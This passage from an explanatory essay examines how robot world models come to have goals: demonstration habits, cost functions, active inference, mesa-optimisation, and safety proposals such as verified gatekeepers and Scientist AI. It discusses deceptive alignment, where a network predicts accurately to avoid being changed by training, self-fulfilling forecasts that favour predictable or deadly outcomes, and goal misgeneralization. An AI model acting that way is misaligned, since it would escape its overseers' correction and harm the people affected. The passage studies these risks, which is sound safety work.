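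LeWAM literally passes the test of separate training, since no cost shaped its world model. But the demonstrators' choices did shape it, because the policy loss also trains the shared encoder. On the tasks Fu and colleagues examined, a linear formula predicted upcoming actions more accurately from LeWAM's embeddings than from LeWorldModel's. One version of LeWAM accepts a goal picture, which a designer can replace, but the version on the physical arm has no cost or goal input.

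### How habit and cost combine

If a robot has both a habit and a supplied cost, the result depends on how the program combines them. Let the cost of shelf A be 1 and that of shelf B be 0, so the designer prefers B by one unit. A common rule multiplies the habit $h$ by a factor that shrinks as the cost $c$ grows:

$$p(a)\;\propto\;h(a)\,e^{-\beta c(a)}$$

The number $\beta$ is the weight on the cost. With $\beta = 1$, shelf A scores 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.29 and shelf B scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, so the robot still chooses A about 60% of the time. This rule exactly minimises the sum of $\beta$ times the expected cost and the KL divergence from the habit. Dreamer 4 uses the same kind of KL penalty.

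| Weight on the cost | Share of boxes on shelf A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 1.39 | 50% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 5 | 3% |

The robot's behaviour responds to the cost, so it might pass a test that checked only whether the cost is replaceable. It still fails the third test, because the recordings bias it towards a shelf that the designer scored as worse. The zero-cost check detects this bias, since a robot with no cost would still put 80% of the boxes on A. Whether such an inherited habit should be called a goal is a separate question.

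A stronger weight on the cost makes the habit matter less, but it can't help with an action that never occurs in the recordings, because zero times any factor is zero. It also brings back the errors described in the previous section, because the world model is often least accurate for actions that people rarely took.

Planners like LeWAM's set this balance less visibly, through the number of plans they draw from the policy. Suppose the policy ignores the designer's preference and the planner takes the proposal with the lowest cost. It chooses A only if every proposal goes to A, which happens with probability $0.8^N$ for $N$ proposals. That is 51% for three proposals and less than 0.1% for 32, which Fu and colleagues used in one experiment. But if people had chosen shelf B in only 1% of the recordings, all 32 proposals would miss it 72% of the time.

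In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) describe a different system that is also called LeWAM. Its planner searches only over the noise from which the policy generates actions, so every candidate is an action that the policy was trained to produce. They restricted the search because a planner that searched freely exploited errors in world models trained on about 200 human demonstrations per task. The restriction improved performance in simulation, but it also means that the planner can only use the cost to choose among the kinds of action the demonstrators took.

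A planner can avoid much of the bias towards common actions by listing the options instead of drawing them at random. In *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026) had a planner choose among whole skills of a demonstration-trained policy by their predicted distance from a goal. Random draws from a simple bell curve landed mostly on the most common skill, so they gave each skill a separate code and the planner could go through the codes one by one. If both shelves are listed once, a planner that picks the lower cost chooses B every time. The demonstrations still determine which skills exist, but not how often the robot uses each one.

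Without a cost function, an engineer can strengthen the effect of the instruction instead. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes another NVIDIA world-action model, which uses classifier-free guidance with a strength of 3. This method amplifies the difference between predictions with and without a given input. Suppose the words "shelf B" raise the predicted share of B from 20% to 40% and lower that of A from 80% to 60%. In its ideal form, guidance of strength 3 weights each shelf by the cube of its share with the instruction, divided by the square of its share without it. B then scores 1.6 and A 0.34, so the robot chooses B about 83% of the time. But the method can only amplify an effect that the instruction already has. If "shelf B" left the prediction unchanged, A would stay at 80%.

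### Active inference and the dark room

The designs above omit a separate cost for practical reasons. In active inference, a theory of the brain and behaviour developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, the omission is a matter of principle. According to the theory, a creature has a model that predicts its sensations, and it reduces the mismatch between predicted and actual sensations by correcting the model and by acting. It reaches for a cup because it predicts the feeling of the cup in its hand, and the movement makes the prediction come true. A preference is then a prior belief inside the predictive model, much as goals in Bayesian JEPA are probability distributions.

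To choose between plans, an active-inference agent minimises expected free energy. For a plan $\pi$ and one future step, with hidden states $s$, observations $o$, the agent's predictions $Q$ and its preferences $P(o\mid C)$, this is

$$G(\pi)=-\,\mathbb E_Q\big[\ln Q(s\mid o,\pi)-\ln Q(s\mid\pi)\big]\;-\;\mathbb E_Q\big[\ln P(o\mid C)\big]$$

The first term is the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state. The second term is low when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. Because of the minus signs, a good plan is informative, leads to preferred observations, or both.

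A well-known objection is that an agent that acts to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing unexpected happens in it. Ring and Orseau's agent that is rewarded for correct predictions has the same weakness. The objection doesn't apply to V-JEPA 2's pretraining, which reduces prediction errors only by changing the network's weights and has no control over what the camera records next.

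Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on what the agent's model predicts. An animal whose model predicts regular food would find a long stay in an empty dark room very surprising, so it would leave. The information term in expected free energy adds another reason to leave, because an agent learns nothing from a room it already knows.

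Suppose a robot's preferences give a charged battery a probability of 0.9 and an empty one 0.1. If it stays in a dark cupboard, its battery will certainly run down, which scores −ln 0.1 = 2.30 (lower is better), and it will learn nothing. If it goes out, it has a 70% chance of charging, for an expected score of 0.76. It will also find out which of two equally likely bays holds the charger, and this information gain of ln 2 = 0.69 is subtracted from the score. The expected free energy is 2.30 for staying and 0.07 for going out, so the robot goes out.

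This reply answers the objection, but largely by writing the goal into the prior. Aiming to predict well does not by itself explain why the robot should expect a full battery, so evolution or a designer has to supply that expectation. As with the priors in Bayesian JEPA, the negative logarithm of a preference is an ordinary cost. Many active-inference programs store the preferences in a separate table from those that describe how the world works. An engineer can replace this table as easily as a cost function, although the information term would still make the robot explore.

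The separation between predictions and preferences disappears if the robot learns both from the same recordings. Suppose its battery was empty in 90% of them, so its learned preferences are reversed and it favors an empty battery. Staying in the cupboard now has an expected free energy of 0.11. Going out has an expected free energy of 0.95, which is its expected cost of 1.64 minus 0.69 for the value of the information. The robot therefore stays in the cupboard.

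## Whether predictive pretraining produces goals of its own

The robot in the cupboard favours an empty battery because people chose to program it to treat learned predictions as preferences. Predictive pretraining, as in V-JEPA 2, involves no such choice. A network trained only to predict recordings could still have an emergent goal, meaning a stable tendency to bring about some outcome that no designer put into the cost function.

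### Why the loss doesn't reward steering

Predictive pretraining looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the smallest average error on a set of recordings $D$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is what the network $f_\theta$ receives, $y$ is what it has to predict, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The recorded data $D$ does not depend on $\theta$. If a cup near the edge of a table falls in 30% of the many clips that show one, the best forecast of a fall is 30%. A forecast of 0% would not prevent any of the falls, because the clips already exist. Training rewards an output for matching the recording and never for what the output causes, so it would not reinforce a tendency to steer the world.

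In a JEPA this is not quite true, because the target is an embedding, and training can change embeddings. The network could lower its loss by making its targets easier to predict, with representation collapse as the extreme case. V-JEPA 2's stop-gradient prevents the loss from changing the targets directly. Even if some of this incentive remains, it changes only how the network represents the cup. That can distort a supplied cost, but it doesn't give the robot a goal to act on.

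*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap in this argument for language models. In historical training data, the network's own predictions never influenced the outcome, so training gives it no incentive either to take such influence into account or to ignore it. Once people or machines act on the predictions, the network's behaviour depends on how it generalises, which the loss does not determine. The argument therefore shows that pretraining does not select for steering, but a pretrained network might still steer outcomes.

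### Representing a goal, imitating it and having it

In the earlier example, an operator puts 80% of the boxes on shelf A. A network represents the operator's goal if it uses the destination to predict the arm's path. It imitates the goal if a program sends its predicted movements to the motors and the boxes end up on shelf A. It has the goal if its outputs keep bringing boxes to shelf A no matter whose movements it is predicting.

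One can distinguish the last two by changing the operator. If the network receives the start of a recording by a second operator, who always uses shelf B, a good imitator will switch to B, whereas a network with a goal of its own would keep favouring A. Moving shelf A across the room is a poorer test, because people find a shelf that has moved, so a good imitator will too. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor can do only the first of the three, since it outputs embeddings, not movements.

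The essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, draws a similar distinction for language models. GPT, a family of models trained to predict text, does not seem to pursue one goal across everything it writes, but the right opening text makes it behave in a goal-directed way. The essay therefore calls the model a simulator and the characters it writes "simulacra", some of which have goals and some of which do not. It applies this description to GPT insofar as GPT is "inner-aligned", meaning that the network actually does what its training objective specifies. This is a significant condition, because the dispute is over whether a predictor might be doing something else.

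### When predictions change the data

The no-incentive argument depends on the network being trained on recordings it cannot affect. Suppose a warehouse robot's world model forecasts whether boxes will block an aisle in an hour, and the staff read the forecast. When the forecast is above 50%, they give up on clearing the aisle, and boxes block it 95% of the time. When the forecast is lower, they keep clearing, and boxes block it 10% of the time. Forecasts of 95% and 10% would therefore both be accurate. If the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the average penalty is 0.20 for the 95% forecast and 0.33 for the 10% forecast, because the outcome is more certain when the staff give up.

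Ordinary retraining can lead to either forecast, depending on where the model starts. If a model starts with a forecast of 30%, the aisle will be blocked 10% of the time, and retraining will move the forecast to 10%. A model that starts at 60% ends up at 95% by the same process. But if engineers ran several versions and kept the one with the best record in use, they would keep the 95% version, and the aisle would stay blocked 95% of the time. This selection rewards a model for its influence on the warehouse, even though each version was trained only to match recordings.

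A more capable model could find such forecasts itself. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider a model that forecasts share prices and accounts for the fact that people trade on its forecasts. It might predict a fall that prompts people to sell, and their selling then causes the fall. A forecast that stays true after people react to it is called a fixed point, and a model that selects among fixed points by accuracy will favour those that lead to more predictable worlds. Hubinger and colleagues find this worrying because living people are harder to predict than dead ones, so such a model could favour forecasts that lead to people's deaths.

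This route requires a model to both represent its own influence and use it to choose a forecast. Hubinger and colleagues think models could plausibly maximise their accuracy in this way, but do not assume that they generally will. One remedy they discuss is to decide at random whether anyone reads the forecast, and to ask the model what happens if nobody does. They are pessimistic about it because other predictive systems might still anticipate the forecast and act on it.

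In V-JEPA 2-AC, only the planner uses the predictions, and the model is not trained further. A robot that keeps learning from its own recordings does form a feedback loop, because its predictions affect which actions it takes and therefore what it records. But each round of training compares the predictions with what actually happened, so the loop mostly corrects errors.

### A robot that collects its own data

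A robot that chooses its own data can lower its prediction error without learning anything, by going where little happens. Pae (2026), in *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents*, built an agent that does this in a simulated grid. The grid has three zones of 5 by 9 squares that differ only in how noisy the agent's observations are, with noise levels of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05. There is no task and no external reward. A world model learns to predict the next observation, and a policy $\pi$ learns from the model's squared error $c_t$ after each action, compared with a baseline $b_t$:

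$$\mathcal L_{\text{actor}}=(c_t-b_t)\,\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

If the baseline is 0.3 and an action leads to an error of 0.5, minimising this makes the action less likely. (The paper prints the formula with a minus sign, which would make the agent seek out errors, but its description and results fit the version above.) At the start of training, the agent wandered through all three zones. By the last 20 of 200 episodes, it spent nearly all its time in the quietest one, on average over five runs.

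This behavior is the dark-room problem in a working program, but it doesn't show that learning to predict creates a preference for quiet places. Pae wrote the prediction error into the policy's cost and intended the training to produce this preference. Plan2Explore's curiosity reward instead trains its agent to seek what it cannot yet predict. Whether such an agent hides or explores depends on the rule that trains its policy, and in both cases a person wrote that rule. Staying in the third zone is an instrumental goal for Pae's agent because it serves the cost Pae supplied, though an observer might take it for an emergent goal because nobody told the agent to stay there.

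*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* includes a table that translates between the terms used for simulators and those used in active inference. It pairs a simulator with the brain's generative model, and the loss on a training set with the minimisation of prediction error. The comparison is close for learning but can mislead about action, because a network does not act during pretraining.

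### Search inside the network

Training could also produce a network that runs its own search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through options for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in but is not an optimiser, because it doesn't search. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner is an optimiser, and people programmed both its search and its objective. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that has learned to search, and its mesa-objective is the objective of that search. No programmer writes the mesa-objective, and it persists because it worked during training.

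The goal an agent learns can differ from the one its reward was meant to teach. In a hypothetical example from the paper, an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and either goal earns full reward in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red boxes, an agent that had learned to look for red things would go to the boxes instead of the doors.

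To explain when training would favour a learned search, Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model. Effort counts in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Let $P$ be the total effort of training, $N$ the number of situations that need different behaviour, $x$ the effort the finished network can spend on the situation in front of it, and $f(x)$ the training effort needed to build that ability. The effort that goes into each situation is

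$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

If $P=100$ and $f(x)=10x$, then with 5 situations a network that doesn't search gets 20 bits of effort per situation, while one that can search with 4 bits gets 60/5 + 4 = 16. With 50 situations, the figures are 2 and 5.2, so the network that searches does better. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model's assumptions are questionable. They expect a pressure towards short programs, memory within the network and a need to model people to favour search too. A limit on computing time works against search. So does gradient descent, which improves a network in small steps and will miss a search procedure that brings no benefit until most of it is in place.

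The paper is theoretical and deals mainly with reinforcement learning. Internet video is varied enough for the toy model to favour search, but the search that helps a predictor is a search for the right prediction. To predict how a person will cross a crowded room, for example, the network might search for a short path to the exit. That search would have a real objective, reaching the exit, but the objective would belong to the person in the video. If the network assumed that everyone had this objective, it would mispredict people heading for the window, and training on the prediction loss would correct the error.

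The loss would not correct a network with some long-term aim of its own that predicts accurately as a means to that aim, for example to avoid being changed by further training. This is called deceptive alignment. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues give three reasons to think it less likely in predictors than in other systems:

- Once a network has a good model of the world, "predict accurately" takes little extra information to specify. "Satisfy human preferences" takes much more, which makes it relatively easier for training to find some simple wrong goal instead.
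- Knowing that it is a network in training improves its predictions only slightly.
- The loss scores each prediction separately and does not reward planning ahead.

They also see a weakness in the first reason. A predictor has to represent how its data was produced, including which camera recorded it and who selected the clips, and many accounts of that process fit the training data but lead to different predictions later. They conclude that prediction is the easiest case of this problem that they know of, but that someone should still inspect the network.

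### Predicting people who have goals

A good model of human behaviour has to represent planning, because people plan. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues conclude that pretrained language models will contain the mechanisms for pursuing long-term goals, even if they use them only for prediction. This could matter for robots.

The first requires no change to the network. If a program executes the predicted behaviour of an agent, the robot acts on that agent's goals, just as world-action models already reproduce their operators' habits. The robot's goals then depend on which agent the network is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a model that predicts the output of another, dangerous AI system. In the corresponding but less dramatic case in robotics, a network trained partly on recordings of robots with faulty cost functions could reproduce their faults when its input looks like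 one of those recordings.

The second way is through further training. When engineers fine-tune a pretrained model by reinforcement learning, it no longer has to predict everybody, only to behave like one very helpful agent. Gradient descent might then keep the planning machinery, discard the rest and connect that machinery directly to the output, so that the model becomes an agent with its own goals instead of modelling one. Alternatively, fine-tuning might only select which character the model predicts, which is called the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Hubinger and colleagues call this hypothesis plausible but uncertain. To keep the model a predictor, they suggest mixing pretraining into the later training or penalising departures from the pretrained model. Dreamer 4 similarly penalises departures from its imitation of human players,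 though its designers did not present this as a safeguard against new goals.

If goals do arise this way, they form when later training on reward makes use of what the model learned in pretraining. The argument gives no reason to expect goals in a frozen predictor such as V-JEPA 2-AC's, which is never trained on reward.

### From competence to a world model, and not back

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good at many goals must have learned a world model. The theorem doesn't imply the converse, that a system with a world model has goals.

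It assumes a world with a finite number of states, fixed probabilities of moving between them, at least two possible actions, and some route from every state to every other. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal as input, and always does the same thing in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

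In the proof, an observer extracts the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose a gripper's attempt to grasp a slippery cup succeeds 70% of the time, and only the agent knows this. The agent must make ten attempts, and its first action commits it to the goal of succeeding either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. With $r=6$, the chances are 35% and 65%, so a perfect agent picks the second goal. With $r=7$, they are 62% and 38%, so it picks the first. An observer who sees the choice change between 6 and 7 can infer that a grasp succeeds between about 65% and 74% of the time. More attempts narrow the range. By repeating this for every state and action, the observer recovers the whole world model without looking inside the agent.

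For an imperfect agent, if $P$ is a true transition probability and $\hat P$ the recovered one, the error satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P=0.7$ and $\delta=0.1$, the recovered probability is off by at most about 7 percentage points for goals of up to 101 subgoals, and by at most 0.7 points for goals of up to 10,001. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

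A second theorem covers agents that care only about the result of their next action. Even a perfect agent of this kind only has to know which action is best, so nobody can recover any of the transition probabilities from its choices. V-JEPA 2-AC plans one step ahead, so under this theorem it would not have needed a world model, and it has one because its engineers trained one.

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older kinds of inference. Planning takes a world model and a goal and yields a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a world model and a policy and yields a goal. Their method takes a policy and a goal and yields a world model. Each derives one of the three from the other two, so a world model alone determines neither the goal nor the policy. The gripper on the rail, for example, used the same model to go to +2 and to −2.

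The theorem also doesn't explain where the agent's goals come from, since it takes them as given. Richens and colleagues point out that it proves the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, see only part of the state, or are competent at fewer goals. These conditions are closer to those of real robots, but the extended result still does not show that a world model produces goals.

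### What experiments have found

There is good evidence that a trained agent can pursue something other than its reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on the video game *CoinRun*, where the coin it was rewarded for collecting always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, so it had kept its skills but used them for the wrong thing, much like the agent in the red-door example. But this agent was trained with a reward from the start, so the experiment provides little evidence about pretraining. It also doesn't show whether the agent searched for the end of the level or had simply learned to run right.

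In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked language models which of two described outcomes they preferred and fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger models had more coherent preferences. But in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences models express can change considerably with the format of the question, which makes it doubtful that a fitted function describes something stable. Even stable stated preferences would not show that a model tends to act to bring about the outcomes it prefers.

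Most of the models in *Utility Engineering* had also gone through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning after pretraining, and developers use these steps to give a model a consistent character. A cleaner experiment would ask each model the same questions before and after that training. But a purely pretrained model answers as some character in a text would, so the researchers would also have to vary the character and see which preferences remained.

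The audit *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) bears on a related inference, that an agent which acts better after learning to predict has gained something from its predictions. The researchers trained a language model to predict its next observation in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. One version was rewarded for matching the true next observation, another for matching an observation from an unrelated moment, and a third by coin flip.

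| Training | Correct predictions | Success per attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| True observations | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Mismatched observations | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| Coin-flip reward | 53% | 30% | 87% |

Training on mismatched targets made the model a much worse predictor than it had been before, yet its success rate tripled. All three trained versions repeated themselves less and considered more alternative actions, so they looked more purposeful. An observer could easily have attributed this to a better understanding of the household. Correct targets helped a little on single attempts. Without a list of permitted actions, however, the version trained on correct targets solved 53% of tasks within 64 attempts, compared with 74% for the coin-flip version.

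Che and colleagues measured success at tasks they supplied, not whether the model had goals of its own. They also started from an instruction-tuned model and added reinforcement learning or, in further tests, distillation from a teacher model, so the audit doesn't isolate predictive pretraining either. Nor does it show that prediction is useless for acting. They cite a controlled Rubik's cube study in which models that represented the cube's state more accurately gained more from later reinforcement learning.

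None of these experiments used a robot world model, and none tested whether a network trained only to predict has goals of its own. The robot studies in earlier sections measured how often a robot reached the goals people gave it, and none ran the robot without a goal to see what it would do. The closest they come to a test is that RoboJEPA did better at lifting than at pick-and-place, which is weak evidence against a strong influence from the operators' purposes.

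## What designers can inspect and change in each case

When a robot heads for the wrong place, the designer's options depend on where the goal came from. If the goal is in the supplied cost function, the designer can read it and replace it. If the robot inherited the goal from demonstrations, the designer has to search the recordings and usually retrain the robot. If the goal arose during training, it appears in neither the cost function nor the recordings, so the designer can inspect only the robot's behaviour and the numbers inside its network.

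| Where the goal lies | What a designer can read | What a designer can replace | What a designer can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied cost | the formula or picture, but not easily the embedding it relies on | the cost, usually without retraining the world model | that a plan keeps to a written limit, if the world model is right |
| Demonstrations | the recordings, and how often each outcome occurs in them | the recordings, followed by retraining | how often the habit appears in chosen test scenes |
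| Training itself | only behaviour and internal activations | the weights, by further training with uncertain effect | very little so far |

One robot can fall under several rows, like the shelf robot whose designer adds a cost to a habit learned from an operator.

### Proofs about a plan

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that would back up the first row's claims with proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts. A world model describes how the AI's output would affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier uses the world model to check whether the output meets the specification. The verifier produces a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The AI that proposes the action can remain a black box, because a gatekeeper program blocks any action that fails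 the check.

A robot can completely satisfy a specification, unlike many costs. If the specification is "Stay half a metre away from people", a robot 0.6 metres away gains nothing by moving farther, whereas a cost on closeness keeps the planner searching for a lower value. Dalrymple and colleagues require this property in order to relieve the pressure to optimise.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models from level 0 to 5 and specifications from level 0 to 7, by how much safety each would give if it worked. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor fits level 1 for world models, a trained black-box simulator. The instructions in the Grounded World Model fit level 2 for specifications, ordinary language that a black-box system interprets. Training the world model separately from the cost therefore doesn't by itself make a robot easy to verify.

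Any proof holds only relative to the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan with proven safety over $n$ steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The error rate also has to hold for the plans the robot chooses, and the planner on Wall tended to select actions whose outcomes its model predicted wrongly.

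A model can be correct without being precise. As Nora Ammann explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a model may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50. This prediction is a sound overapproximation if the true value always falls within the predicted range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way, by specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and having a verifier check every one.

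Suppose a person in a workshop can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. For the next half second, the robot has to avoid a circle with a radius of 1 metre around that person. Over five seconds the radius grows to 10 metres, which may cover the whole workshop and leave the robot unable to do any work, even though the model is still sound.

Critics expect this to happen wherever a robot works in the open world. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules. A commenter under Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop where the paper took shape, called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans,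 sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that people could neither read nor use in a proof. The objection has less force for a robot in a fenced cell, since engineers already prove limits on collisions for some robot controllers.

Ammann's programme, Safeguarded AI, belongs to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its tools were originally meant to control physical systems. General AI models then improved faster than expected, so ARIA cancelled its plan to fund a team to develop specialised ones (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications will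 be in cybersecurity, and "robotics in human environments" appears only in an appendix of possible uses.

In an earlier American programme, formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But proving that software resists intruders doesn't require a model of what a robot arm might do to a person.

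### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Scientist AI also relies on separation, but its aim is a predictor that never acquires goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a world model that generates theories to explain data, together with an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, developed the idea into a formal safety argument. Their system works in three stages:

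1. A program labels the data. If a manual says that an arm is safe, the program records "the manual claims that the arm is safe". It reserves plain factual statements for measurements, proofs, executed computations and hypotheses.
2. The predictor learns to estimate how probable each statement is, given all the data. "The arm is safe" is then a hypothesis that may or may not explain why the manual's author wrote the sentence.
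3. Before the system releases an answer or an action, a guardrail asks the predictor how likely harm would be, and withholds anything too risky.

The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the system answers with the log-odds if it doesn't. If the probability of harm is 1% without the answer and 5% with it, the log-odds rise from −4.6 to −2.9, an increase of about 1.7. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail withholds the answer. If answering raised the probability only to 2%, the increase would be 0.7 and the guardrail would release the answer.

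The central requirement is consequence-invariance, which means that the effects of the predictor's answers never influence its training. This turns the argument that predictive pretraining doesn't reward steering into a design rule. It also means engineers can't choose between versions of the predictor based on their performance in deployment, because that would preserve the self-fulfilling forecast of a blocked warehouse aisle. V-JEPA 2-AC's training already meets much of this requirement.

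The safety argument bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, defined as one whose use behind the guardrail would still raise the risk of a certain harm above a limit:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is how much training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a million and training multiplied it by at most 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small but do not measure them.

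They themselves raise the main objection, that the network might develop an internal search with its own aim. They answer that serious harm would still require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that such patterns are rare. Their rarity depends on what produces them. If six errors are independent and each has a 1 in 10 chance, all six occur together one time in a million. If a single hidden aim produces all six, the pattern is as common as that aim. The bound takes this rarity as an input, so it cannot establish how rare the patterns are.

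The proposal is still at an early stage. Bengio and colleagues state requirements for the data-labeling program but don't supply one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from Bengio's nonprofit, proposes experiments to test the assumptions. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that it will use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components. The predictor works with statements in language, so using it to check a robot would also require a reliable description of each planned movement.

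### Whoever writes the cost directs the robot

A cost function that designers can easily replace is also easy for others to misuse. A robot that keeps away from people needs a world model that predicts where they will walk, and someone who reverses the sign of one cost term could use the same predictions to make the robot approach them. The replacement test doesn't measure whether the new goal is good, so the robot would pass it by pursuing the attacker's goal.

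Neither programme solves this problem. A verifier checks a plan against whatever specification it receives, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally determine which risks are acceptable. Ammann's programme funds work on whose preferences should count and on how outsiders can tell that a proof applies to the system in use. LawZero says that its safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that some operators might knowingly release self-preserving AI because they misjudge the risk, want profit, or would like machines to replace humanity.

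A manufacturer could require two people to approve every new cost function and build the robot to reject unapproved ones. LeCun's hard-wired drives would give stronger protection, but they would also prevent the designer from correcting them. A policy without a cost function is only weakly protected, because an attacker has no formula to edit but can still retrain the policy with access to its weights. Retraining may take little data, since NVIDIA's GR00T 2 learned many new tasks from five demonstrations each.

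### Habits in the recordings

With inherited goals, the designer can count how often each choice appears in the recordings and correct an imbalance. If 800 recordings show a box going to shelf A and 200 show it going to shelf B, the program can count each shelf B recording four times in training, which removes the preference from the data. This works only for habits that someone has thought to count. If the operators always lifted cups over a keyboard, the balanced data would still contain that habit.

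Behavioural tests can reveal some of the rest. The tester prepares pairs of scenes differing in one detail that shouldn't matter to the task, and checks whether the robot acts differently. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) used such tests on GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model saw a complete maze as text and chose one step at a time to reach a goal square. The main test covered 300 mazes of different sizes and densities, with ten runs in each.

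The model made more wrong moves in larger and denser mazes, but reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves led towards the key. In a different maze, which had two equally short paths, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which would mean that an inherited habit competed with the stated goal.

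They then trained probes, small networks that read a chosen fact from another network's internal activations. From the activations before the model began to reason, a probe identified what occupied a given square with about 70% accuracy. Its estimates of the model's own position and the goal's were off by less than two squares on average. The researchers used these readings to draw the maze as the model seemed to represent it. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the decoded one. Chance explains some of these matches, because several moves may be correct at once, but the result suggests that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a different goal, much as the robot hand without touch hovered because of bad predictions.

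A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it. Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's moves by replacing its activations with those from a maze where the agent or goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions the probes read, had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the squares' positions in the text or just before the answer.

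The study's method transfers to robots, but its numbers don't, because it tested one language model in a small, fully visible world, with a goal stated in words, and the model had undergone far more than predictive pretraining. A tester could place a cup that has no role in the task beside a robot's path, or use a probe to distinguish a wrong belief about a cup's position from a wrong goal. Singh's formula for recovering an agent's position from its embedding is a probe of this kind. But a probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find goals that somebody already suspects. And if a probe found an operator's goal in V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor, it might only mean that the predictor represents what people do.

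### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the goal

Even perfect knowledge of how an agent behaves in every situation would not reveal its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for an observer who doesn't know how well the agent plans. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy $\pi$. Any pair that satisfies

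$$p(R)=\pi$$

explains the behaviour. For every policy and every reward, some planner fits, since one can always define a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward. Three explanations fit a gripper that always moves right:

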